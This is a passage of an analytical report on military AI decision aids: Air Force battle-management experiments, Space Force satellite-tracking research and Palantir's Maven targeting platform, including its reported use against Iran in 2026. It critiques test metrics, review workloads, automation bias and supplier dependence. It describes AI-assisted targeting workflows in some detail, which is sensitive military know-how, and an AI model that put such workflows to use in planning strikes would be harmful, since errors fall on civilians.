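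Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations, not naval or electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The group also included senior people, Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, but the published 48 percent doesn't show how much better they did.

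The operators also had to work without their usual systems and classified performance data. Unclassified substitutes let the companies take part without months of security checks. Both people and programs received about 20 pages of material, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Unlike the best programs, people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure.

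The developers at the company with the 97 percent score had prepared that material carefully, putting all the data into a common format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form the program could use. This is legitimate engineering, but it means human work before the test contributed to the machine's score. In a war the data would change daily, and somebody would have to keep preparing it. Without such preparation, programs can fail to recognize a message, as some did in DASH 2.

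The headline comparison also compares the best of several programs with typical people. A fairer test would compare the best program with the best crew, or the average program with the average crew. The Air Force has not published the other programs' scores, so it is unclear whether most of the programs beat the operators or only one did.

The result also does not show that developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, for example by telling a crew that an airfield had closed. A program could handle that announcement correctly and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. The absence of hallucinations does not show that the problem was fixed either, because failing to account for clouds does not involve inventing anything. Even the best program had 3 percent of its plans rejected, although no one observed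 a hallucination.

"Viable and tactically valid" is also a limited standard, because a plan can meet it and still be worse than another plan. The Army's COA-GPT test at least ran each plan in a simulated battle, whereas the published DASH 3 figures do not cover how the plans would have turned out. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the programs' output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point.

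DASH 3 is still good evidence that software can help an ordinary crew with unfamiliar problems. The gap between 48 and 97 percent is large, and a war involving several services would probably give battle managers many problems they hadn't trained for. The result doesn't show that software plans better than experienced specialists using their own systems. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the 13 decisions. The tools date from 2025 and were coded in a short time, so better models and more development time should improve them.

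### The capstone and the 2026 experiments

A parallel series of "capstone" exercises tests tools that are closer to service than those in DASH. One in November 2025 used Palantir software to help automate matching weapons to targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025). The organizers made the scenario harder by adding threats, bad weather, weapons shortages and closed air bases. Finney said, without giving figures, that operators made faster and more accurate decisions.

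In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH, in which the "M" stands for "Multi". Six companies and a military team again took part, and members of the Space Force joined the crews. One company's program might identify the possible actions, another's might match the weapons, and a third's might write the plan. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

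As with COA-GPT, this design makes parts easy to swap, but errors can build up along the chain of programs. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. A mistake in the first step is especially serious, because the second program may then choose a suitable weapon for a target that nobody should attack.

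The most useful number from MASH comes from Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. Before Sochia's team had the tool, one tasking took 50 minutes to an hour. With it, the team completed five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes. That is five or six times faster, far short of 400. The figure is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, but it measures how long a crew takes to finish its work, rather than how long a program takes to produce a list.

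Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported on MASH in July. Early trends matched the previous gains in speed.

Another DASH followed that month. Its organizers built the setup so that software could move directly to classified networks, according to the official U.S. Air Force account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. The ABMS team had started to use ambiguous problems, in which operators weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. These are closer to what Doctrine Note 25-1 calls complex problems, and they are harder to score because two experts may disagree about which plan is better. The account gives no figures for speed or viability.

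### The cost of checking

After DASH 2, Gen. Claude said a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure the options were viable. The eight-second figure does not include the time this check takes. The Air Force does not appear to have published that time, but one can calculate how quick the checks must be for the software to save time.

People took 16 minutes (960 seconds) to produce three options, while the software took eight seconds to produce ten. The difference leaves 952 seconds for checking the software's options, or about 95 seconds each. If one person reviews all ten and each review takes longer than that, the software no longer saves time.

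This comparison favors people too much because it assumes that nobody needs to check their plans, although about half of the human options in DASH 3 failed. If a reviewer also checks the three human options, the two methods take equally long when each review lasts 136 seconds. The table gives the total time for one problem, with one reviewer checking the options one at a time.

| Time to review one option | People write 3, reviewer checks 3 | Software writes 10, reviewer checks 10 | Software writes 10, reviewer checks 3 |
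|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 17.5 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 22 minutes | 20.1 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 31 minutes | 50.1 minutes | 15.1 minutes |

If each review takes thirty seconds, using the software is much faster overall, but thirty seconds may be too short to find an error like the infrared weapon. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. If each review takes five minutes, checking ten machine options takes much longer than having people write three and checking those.

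Showing the reviewer only three options keeps nearly all of the 16-minute advantage, however long each review takes. Reviewing ten options is slow because there are so many, not because a machine wrote them. A crew in a hurry needs a short list, though ten options may still be worth the time if the eighth is much better than the first three.

### How many options, and how many reviewers

The options on a short list may all be bad. If each option has a 70 percent chance of being valid and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are invalid is less than 3 percent. But the errors may well be related. If the program has no weather data and all three options use infrared weapons, a cloudy day rules out all three, and adding seven more infrared options would not help.

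The three options should therefore differ in more than detail. A strike by an aircraft, a missile from a destroyer and a cyberattack would give the commander more of a choice than three routes for the same aircraft. As with the refueling planner, an ordinary program could first remove options that break known rules, such as those that use infrared weapons under cloud. The reviewer could then concentrate on problems that no rule covers, and could open the rest of the list if all three looked poor.

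The number of options also determines how many people a headquarters needs. If it faces 20 problems in an hour, as in DASH 2, and reviewing each option takes two minutes, checking three options per problem would occupy two reviewers for the full hour. Checking ten would take 400 minutes of work and require seven reviewers. Checking all 6,000 solutions that one company's program generated would take 200 hours of work, or 200 reviewers for an hour. If people wrote the plans instead, at 16 minutes per problem, the headquarters would need five or six crews as well as two reviewers.

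Software can therefore reduce the number of people who write plans, but it makes experienced reviewers more important. Several reviewers can finish a list sooner by splitting it, but the total work stays the same, and someone still has to compare the options they approve. Tired reviewers may also be more prone to automation bias.

The reviewers need a mix of expertise too. An air battle manager can judge whether a fighter has enough fuel but may not know whether a destroyer can spare the missiles. Battle managers also can't order a space or cyber operation themselves. Ohlund compares their role to that of a staff officer who prepares a "menu of decisions" for a general. A reviewer who doesn't understand destroyers may leave out options that use them.

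## The US Space Force: tracking and command in orbit

Space Force members joined the Air Force's planning experiments in 2026, but much of their own service's work comes before planning. The service must find out what is in orbit, who owns it and what it is doing, which it calls space domain awareness. Its doctrine covers this tracking in detail but does not specify how people and software should divide the decisions that follow.

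### Watching objects from a distance

Satellite operators see almost everything through radars, telescopes and radio receivers. They can rarely send something to take a closer look, as an Army officer can with a patrol or a ship's captain with a helicopter. In July 2023 there were about 8,400 working satellites and 44,900 other tracked objects in space, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 3-100, Space Domain Awareness* (2023). The number of satellites has grown since then because companies keep launching large constellations.

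Every kind of sensor has gaps. Radar works at night and through cloud, but its signal weakens with distance. Telescopes are better for distant satellites, but they need a clear sky and measure direction but not distance. Ground-based telescopes can usually see a satellite in low orbit only briefly, around dawn and dusk. Radio receivers work in any weather, but only while the satellite transmits.

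Between observations, operators use physics to estimate where a satellite is. A satellite with its engine off follows a predictable path, but in low orbit drag from the thin upper atmosphere is the main uncertainty, and it can be large. In February 2022 a solar storm thickened the atmosphere a day after SpaceX launched 49 Starlink satellites, and 38 of them fell back to Earth.

Even a small maneuver makes the earlier prediction of a satellite's path wrong. The Space Force used to point its sensors mainly at objects it already knew about. It is now adding regular searches, so that a hostile satellite is less likely to surprise it.

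### From a prediction to advice

Suppose a foreign satellite circles the Earth every 95 minutes at a height of about 500 kilometers. It fires a thruster and gains 0.1 meters per second, far less than walking speed, which raises its orbit by about 180 meters on average. A higher orbit takes longer, so the satellite falls behind the position it would otherwise have had. The gap is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. After a day, the satellite is 3 × 0.1 × 86,400 meters, or about 26 kilometers, behind.

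Software could help an operator notice and interpret the change in five steps:

1. *Predict the orbit.* A physics program calculates where the satellite should be at noon on Tuesday. It also estimates the likely error, say 2 kilometers.
2. *Compare.* A radar finds the satellite 26 kilometers behind the predicted position.
3. *Flag the deviation.* The gap is 13 times the likely error, so the program reports a possible maneuver.
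4. *Rank the explanations.* The satellite may have made a routine correction, avoided debris or started to approach another satellite. The radar may also have picked up a different object. Extra drag from a solar storm is unlikely, because it would have lowered the orbit and put the satellite ahead of schedule.
5. *Advise the operator.* The program projects the new orbit forward and finds that it passes close to an American satellite on Friday. It recommends a second observation and shows the evidence for each explanation.

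The third step needs no machine learning. *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (2025) proposes a statistical test that flags a maneuver when an observation is inconsistent with unpowered motion. The number of false flags still depends on the threshold. If errors follow a bell curve and the program flags anything beyond three standard deviations, checking 8,400 satellites once a day will produce about 23 false flags a day by chance alone.

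When a radar fails to find a satellite, the satellite may have maneuvered, or the sensor may have used an outdated orbit or pointed too close to the horizon. Doctrine calls for an immediate search when a suspicious object fails to appear on a pass where the sensor should have detected it.

In the U.S. Space Force publication, people do much of the work in the fourth and fifth steps. Orbital analysts work with intelligence analysts to identify an object and judge the threat, then warn commanders, who decide how to protect the satellite. Moving the satellite uses fuel that is hard to replace, so an enemy could shorten its life by repeatedly making harmless approaches.

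### What machine learning adds

Orbital mechanics can show that a satellite has moved, but not whether the move is normal for that satellite. Machine learning can help by learning how the satellite usually behaves. In *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025), Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger trained a separate model for each of 2,544 Russian objects. The models learned the normal range of six numbers that describe an orbit, then flagged unusual values in the year before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

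The rate of anomalies was 176 percent higher in the six months before the invasion than in the previous six months. This is weak evidence of a usable warning. Most of the 2,544 objects were probably dead satellites, which cannot maneuver, and changes in solar activity can disturb orbits. An analyst would also need to know how often the rate nearly triples when no war follows.

The researchers also had no verified list of suspicious maneuvers. They used statistical outliers as the correct answers, so the scores measure how well each model agreed with a simple formula. Their new model scored 0.764 out of 1, and a much simpler method scored 0.758.

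Another approach is to study satellites in pairs. A satellite being stalked may do nothing unusual, and the stalker's maneuvers may look routine until someone compares the two orbits. *PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) calculated the relative motion of pairs every hour for 14 days. Its program uses the relative speed, the rate at which the distance changes and the angle between the orbits to look for an approach followed by a retreat. It doesn't use distance itself, because some harmless pairs fly closer together than most real stalkers get to their targets.

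### Eleven real approaches

Hostile approaches are rare, and governments keep secret much of what they know about them. Kwon and Yoon found 11 documented cases, all involving Russian inspector satellites, and added 100 simulated ones. They reserved the real cases for testing. The harmless examples included routine maneuvers, neighboring Starlink satellites and pairs that fly in formation for science.

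A program trained on simulated examples can learn to recognize the simulator's output instead of the behavior it is meant to detect. This apparently happened to one of the rival programs. It had the best overall score, mainly because it could tell simulated approaches from formation flying, but it did worse than PairWatch on the real approaches and would have raised a false alarm for roughly one in five routine maneuvers.

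PairWatch ranked all 11 real approaches above all 82 ordinary harmless cases. The researchers then redrew random samples from these cases 1,000 times, which was bound to give perfect separation every time because the original cases were already perfectly separated. The repeated result therefore does not support their conclusion that the finding was not a fluke of a small sample. Even with no errors in 82 harmless cases, the actual false alarm rate could still be more than 3 percent. The researchers also showed only that a suitable threshold existed in the test data, not that an operator could have chosen it beforehand.

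Even a small error rate is a problem because there are so many pairs. Among 8,400 satellites there are about 35 million possible pairs. At the reported speed of 5 milliseconds per pair, one processor core could check them all in about two days, but a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 35,000 false alarms. A practical system would first have to discard pairs that never come near each other.

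PairWatch did little better than chance at distinguishing real approaches from the formation flying of TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two radar satellites that fly as little as 120 meters apart. An analyst who knows the two work together can dismiss an alarm about them at once. Ownership records could therefore remove many false alarms, but they would not show whether a satellite near someone else's is there to photograph it, listen to it or damage it.

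The researchers also tested PairWatch on Shijian-21, a Chinese satellite that approached a dead satellite from China's own BeiDou navigation system in 2022. The program gave the event a high score, which the researchers present as evidence that it works beyond Russian cases. The test suggests that PairWatch can recognize a deliberate approach in a different orbit, but that it cannot tell a hostile approach from a country handling its own satellite.

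More labeled data would help with some of these problems. *Detecting Satellites in Radio-Frequency Data via Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes large labeled datasets as scarce even for the simpler task of detecting satellites. Labels for intent are even harder to get, because often only the operator knows what the satellite is meant to do.

### Plans, tests and old software

Most of the detailed public evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from research, not from Space Force operations. The U.S. Space Force's *Data & Artificial Intelligence FY 2025 Strategic Action Plan* (2025) lists AI-driven anomaly detection among "emerging topics" for research, which suggests it was not yet routine. The plan set a September 2025 deadline for connecting the Unified Data Library, a shared store of tracking data, to orbital analysts' software. By the same date, officials were to identify a standard test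 for language models in space operations and register every use of AI.

A standard test would be useful if it included the fourth step of the example, where a fluent model could easily explain a maneuver confidently but without support from the data. The plan does not specify the tasks.

Older software may limit the value of a good detector, because analysts also need a system that combines the observations and delivers the warning in time. In 2023 GAO reported persistent delays in the program to modernize command and control software for space. That finding is three years old and may not describe the software now in use.

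They also have to take the warning seriously. In Breaking Defense's *To kill the kill chains*, from around the start of 2024, Lt. Col. Ashton Harvey of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, said people usually dismiss an AI's surprising findings as errors, although many turn out to be things nobody had imagined. Pat Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen said one obvious mistake can destroy trust in a program that is nearly always right. Both reactions are the opposite of automation bias. But an operator who sees 23 false flags a day has fairly good reason to doubt the next one, so a record of how often each kind of alarm had been right would help more than a general appeal for trust.

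### What the doctrine leaves open

The U.S. Space Force's main doctrine, *Space Force Doctrine Document 1, The Space Force* (2025), does not mention AI. It calls command and control (C2) "commander driven" and adopts mission command, as the Army does. Equipment may speed up planning and make orders clearer, but such systems "are not the C2 mechanism themselves". The doctrine gives commanders authority but does not specify which decisions they must make personally.

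Delegation is difficult in orbit partly because one satellite may serve commanders in several regions at once. Moving it to help forces in the Pacific could interrupt service in Europe. A subordinate or program given only the Pacific request could make a sensible recommendation that has bad consequences elsewhere.

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (2025), a framework for planners, describes war in space as a human activity, but one with highly automated systems that "filter or reduce human decision making". Satellites need these systems because of the speeds and distances involved and the crowded orbits. The framework calls for detailed analysis of "how and when humans interact with these systems" but does not supply an answer.

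The word "filter" matters because when software discards a track as harmless, no officer sees that decision. The same framework allows forces to defend themselves, with proper authorization, once someone identifies a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". A program that labels a maneuver a hostile approach could strongly influence that judgment, and PairWatch shows that motion alone reveals little about intent.

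The 2025 data and AI plan covers training, data sharing and governance boards, but does not address who decides either. The Department of the Air Force's 2026 strategy for both its services describes AI as a tool that "augments warfighter decision-making", but sets no rule for which decisions stay with people. Unlike the Air Force's command publication, the Space Force's main doctrine does not call for appropriate human judgment when commanders use AI.

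### Ten days or a few seconds

How much to rely on human judgment depends partly on how fast events move. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, takes a day to circle the Earth. An inspector satellite flying 10 kilometers lower than its target gains about 94 kilometers per orbit, so it needs ten days to close a gap of 940 kilometers. In the 95-minute orbit of the earlier example, closing the same gap takes about 16 hours.

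Jamming can cut a satellite link at once, and missile warning leaves minutes. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and a short-range one may arrive in less than five minutes. The doctrine does not assign decisions by speed, but a reasonable division might look like this:

| Event | Time available | What software could do alone | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
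| Approach in geosynchronous orbit | Days or weeks | Track the satellite and request more observations | Whether the approach is hostile and how to respond |
| Approach in low orbit | Hours or days | Also prepare an escape maneuver | Whether to spend the fuel |
| Jamming | Seconds | Switch to another frequency | Whether to attack the jammer |
| Missile launch | Minutes | Calculate the path and alert troops near the likely target | Whether to respond with force |

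Switching frequencies is easy to reverse, so a mistake does little harm. A false missile alert may send troops to shelters for no reason, but that is usually better than a late warning. A false warning of a nuclear attack could be disastrous, and natural events can produce misleading signals. In 2013 a 20-meter asteroid exploded over Russia, damaging more than 7,200 buildings. The U.S. Space Force warns that a similar event today could have catastrophic political consequences. It is therefore more worthwhile to spend extra seconds checking a second type of sensor before deciding to retaliate than before ordering troops to take cover.

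Commanders can also decide in advance how to respond to fast events. Space Force doctrine refers to "conditional authorities", presumably permissions that take effect once certain conditions are met. A commander could approve automatic frequency changes ahead of time, much as an Aegis captain activates a rule before any missile appears. Doctrine favors delegating early because a senior officer can reclaim a risky decision more easily than delegate authority during a fast operation.

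A slow approach leaves time for judgment only if someone notices it early. If the inspector satellite in low orbit maneuvers just after a telescope observes it at dawn, and no other sensor sees it until dusk, about 12 hours of its 16-hour approach will have passed before the operator receives the first flag.

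## Maven Smart System: one tool for every service

The US military services command their forces in different ways, but they increasingly use the same software, Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The system grew out of a project to find objects in drone video. It now combines intelligence on a map, proposes targets and weapons, passes on orders and collects reports. In 2026, American forces used it in a large air campaign against Iran.

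### From drone video to a targeting tool

Project Maven began in 2017, after drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, had helped American forces in Afghanistan adopt an earlier Palantir platform in 2011. That platform merged data and at one point showed that the forces had raided the same location at least 20 times, according to Lawfare. Maven added image recognition. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir joined soon afterwards.

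The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps turned the project into a tool for choosing and attacking targets. C4ISRNet reports that in 2020 the corps' commander, Gen. Michael Kurilla, told his staff to make it the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". Kurilla later took elements of Maven to Central Command.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps did it. A team from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. When changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

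The study is the source of the often-quoted comparison between about 20 people using Maven in an exercise and more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An exercise differs from a real war, and computers and networks had also improved for twenty years, so AI probably explains only part of the reduction in staff.

Army leaders hoped that units could eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

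### A platform for every command

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to expand Maven. It covered the Joint Staff and the Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

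By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of September, which would make it a formal program with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

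The number of Maven users has grown about fivefold in 16 months. Vincent (2025) reports an official count of more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official gave a figure of more than 100,000 in September 2026. The two counts may define users differently, for example by including or excluding people who open Maven only once a month.

Maven is also displacing older software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, and describes new uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting. In the Army, Maven is taking over tasks from the Command Post Computing Environment, the older software for headquarters. The official in charge of the training plan said Maven was reaching units so fast that instructors had to deliver courses as quickly as possible (U.S.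 Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

NATO has bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's operations. Allies were able to take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023 partly because Maven can limit what each user sees by role and security clearance. A language model helps staff look up the rules on which secrets they may share with each country.

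### From a detection to an approval

Stanley publicly demonstrated the targeting workflow in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes the commentary, in which "left click, right click, left click" turns an object on the map into a detection that moves into a workflow. The table applies these steps to the truck on the coast road.

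| Step | What happens to the truck | Main technology |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the data | The drone's video, the ship's radio intercept and the positions of friendly units appear on one map | Ordinary data software |
| Propose a detection | A model draws a box around the truck, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label | Image recognition |
| Nominate a target | The analyst moves the truck onto a list of possible targets | Ordinary workflow software; a language model can summarize related reports |
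| Suggest weapons | The program ranks the battery and the aircraft | A ranking algorithm; a language model can draft a course of action |
| Record the approval | An officer approves or refuses, and an approved strike goes to the unit that will fire | Ordinary workflow software |
| Check the result | New video of the road arrives on the same screen | Video feeds, with image recognition as an aid |

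Errors by Maven's language models are harder to catch than errors by its vision models. When a vision model draws a box around the wrong object, an analyst can check the box against the image. Language models work on more material than anyone can review in full. A former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS said they can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns over time, and officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, checking one day's text would take 25,000 people eight hours. A reviewer can open the reports behind an important summary, but is unlikely to notice if the model left out a crucial report.

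The ordinary software determines what happens after a person approves a target. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026 and reports that parts of the process can be automated to the point where a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on.

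This keeps a human in the loop but removes some accidental checks. When staff had to copy a target through eight or nine systems, they lost time and made typing errors, but each person also had a chance to question an unlikely target, such as a missile launcher parked at a sawmill. A single system needs a deliberate second check instead.

### Operation Epic Fury: the official account

Operation Epic Fury was the 2026 U.S. air campaign against Iran. Stanley said that forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). The White House gave a similar total on April 8, including about 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, about 1,500 in its air defenses and over 2,000 in its command and control.

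Central Command reported 1,000 targets on the first day (Vision of Humanity, *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*). Officials credit Maven with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Forces therefore struck roughly 330 targets a day from the second day to the fourth, close to the average for the whole campaign.

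The high first-day total probably reflects preparation. Planners can study fixed sites such as headquarters and radars for years before a war, so the total doesn't show how fast Maven can help find and check a new target. The number of aircraft and missiles available also limits how many targets a force can strike. CSIS calls the total ten times what was possible before Maven, without separating the effect of the software from that of the available aircraft and missiles.

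Figures on computer use give clearer evidence that staffs relied on Maven more as the war went on. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next and unclassified use 38 percent. Peak daily use of language models, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), rose 4,425 percent, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached some 20 billion tokens a day. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what staffs used the models for. They could have been drafting strike plans, summarizing reports or running agents that repeatedly read the same files.

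In a March 11 statement quoted by CSET, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Stanley later said that people and machines checking each other could reduce mistakes, and that the department was testing its algorithms diligently. Neither official gave an error rate. If 1 percent of the 13,000 targets were wrong, forces would have attacked 130 wrong places.

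### What the press reported

The deadliest reported error came on the first day, when a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Breaking Defense, citing reports, attributes it to outdated intelligence and adds that such errors also happened before AI. The White House maintained that all the targets were legitimate. But the New York Times and other news media reported that civilian facilities were destroyed, and critics blamed overreliance on AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

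The evidence that AI caused the school strike is weak. An outdated database entry can mislead even a planner who uses paper maps. It can also pass through Maven without any failure of image recognition, if the entry describes a school building as part of the base and the model correctly detects a building there. No public inquiry appears to have established whether Maven displayed the old information, how old it was, or whether anyone compared it with recent images. Maven's records might answer some of these questions, since the software stores target nominations and approvals.

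Speed could still have contributed. A planner with two minutes instead of an hour might trust the entry rather than look for children in a week of satellite images. But if staff had approved the target months earlier, the pace on the first day would matter less than the failure to recheck the target before the strike.

Press accounts also disagree about how much AI controlled the campaign. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* describes AI as essentially running the campaign and cites experts who see human oversight becoming a rubber stamp. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although Stanley's demonstration could easily give that impression. The official had called the demonstration video an "extended Palantir commercial" and so had little reason to flatter the department. Target totals cannot settle the disagreement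 because they do not show how long anyone spent on each target.

### The same map and the same mistakes

A shared map can prevent errors that crews make when they lack other units' information. A sailor on USS Sides recognized the airliner that Vincennes shot down, and the Patriot crew that hit the British Tornado could see little of the surrounding airspace. If another unit's assessment had appeared next to the target on either crew's screen, someone might have questioned the decision to fire.

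A shared map can spread a mistake to every service. Suppose an old entry marks a school as a barracks. Army, Navy and Air Force planners all see a barracks, and their agreement looks like confirmation although it comes from one record. If each service kept its own database, one of them might have a newer entry, and the conflict would prompt planners to ask which was right. But a correction in one database may never reach the others, while in Maven one analyst could correct the entry for everyone. The shared map is therefore safer only if people keep checking it, which would be easier if each symbol showed its source and the date of the last check.

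Much useful information never reaches the map. In a 2026 study of other uses for such tools, CSET found that the main obstacle was access to data, not software development. Much of the data exists only within individual units, on slides or in spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself. Missing data can mislead users as much as wrong data. If a supply unit keeps its fuel figures only on a slide, Maven may recommend an aircraft that has no fuel.

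### Dependence on one supplier

Terrill describes Maven as government-owned software that Palantir developed, while Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Both descriptions can be accurate if the government controls the program and its data and Palantir owns the underlying platform. In that case, the Pentagon could end the contract but would have to rebuild much of the tool.

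At least 21 software and AI companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on Maven during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Other companies can connect their sensors and models, which gives the Pentagon some choice over the parts, but those parts run through Palantir's platform. Palantir is also a partner in the data layer of the Army's NGC2, and the Navy's Project Overmatch has its own version of Maven. A security flaw or price increase at Palantir could therefore affect several services. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the hurried move to a program of record had probably left security flaws.

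The Pentagon has already found it hard to replace one part of Maven. Anthropic's Claude models provided all of the system's language features until the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted in remarks quoted by CSIS that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to other models, because connecting software to classified networks takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for those networks. DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* reported that the department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

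Having several models available would protect against losing one supplier, but a staff that switches models mid-campaign has to learn how the new one fails. Replacing Palantir would be harder, because it would change the map, the workflow and the tools that units have built for themselves.

The services also depend on shared computing power. Stanley said in May that the greatest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?" If a war in the Middle East raises demand 45-fold, the same tools may slow down for a headquarters in the Pacific when it needs them, so someone has to decide in advance whose requests come first.

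NATO is more exposed. The White House's June memorandum requires safeguards against a company disabling AI that American personnel depend on. Allies would need similar guarantees in their own contracts. These would have to cover decisions by the American government as well as by Palantir, because the government could order an American company to restrict a foreign customer.

### The Marine Corps and its way of command

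*Warfighting*, the Marine Corps' central doctrine manual since 1997, calls for decentralized command, much like the Army's mission command. It rejects equipment that allows headquarters to overcontrol units in battle. It also favors talking over writing where possible, because tone of voice also conveys meaning.

The Marine Corps adopted Maven largely because other parts of the military already used it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) states that the platform had become the standard for coordinating attacks across several combatant commands. Marines are meant to operate in small units within range of an enemy's weapons and pass targets to Navy ships and Air Force aircraft, so a better Marine system would be less useful if it could not exchange those targets.

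The Marine Corps gained access to Maven in stages. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) described the first license as giving access to all Marines. A detailed message a day later limited access to particular commands on one secret network and left the reserve for later. A new license, which took effect on October 1, 2026, covers every command, including the reserve, on any network its members may use. About 5,500 Marines, or roughly 3 percent of the active-duty force, used Maven in the month before an August training summit, so most of the growth may be still to come.

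Since July 7, 2026, all Marine units have had to report their operations through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an application inside Maven. Marines used to write situation reports as documents, which each headquarters compiled and passed on (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Now they enter separate data points, which AI tools combine into a continuously updated dashboard for commanders.

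This should save a lot of work, because if forty units enter their fuel in the same format, a logistics officer can add it up at once instead of reading forty documents. That removes the obstacle that CSET found. But a form collects only what its designers thought to ask for. Suppose a Marine company watching a strait from an island enters its position, three days of fuel and no enemy contacts. In a written report, the captain might have added that the local fishing boats, which normally leave at dawn, had all stayed in harbor. That could be the most important fact of the day. A free-text box next to the fields would let the captain include it, and a language model could then search for similar remarks from other islands.

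A company that stops transmitting to hide its position may be doing what its commander intended, but on a continuously updated dashboard it looks like a unit with old data. If headquarters keeps asking for an update, the captain has to choose between obeying and staying hidden. Commanders could avoid this by agreeing beforehand how long a unit may stay silent.

The targeting workflow creates a similar pressure. Scarlet Dragon's version of Maven sent strike requests up the chain of command for approval. This suits an air operations center or an Army corps that coordinates many guns, but it fits less well with the Navy's command by negation or with a Marine lieutenant who is supposed to act on the commander's intent. If the software treats no answer as no permission, officers who follow it will wait, whatever their doctrine recommends.

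Maven can give different users different permissions, so a Marine division could let its battalions approve certain targets themselves and only inform headquarters. The 2025 message leaves room for this, since it combines central management "where necessary" with changes by each command. But Marine units also face strong pressure to use a common format. ODIN brings Marine reports into line with the Joint Staff's data requirements, and a July 2026 message, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual*, lists Maven among the standard platforms that units can use instead of buying their own. A Marine commander who wants lower-level units to make decisions will mostly have to arrange this by changing the permissions in Maven.

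## Whether a person who approves AI advice is really deciding

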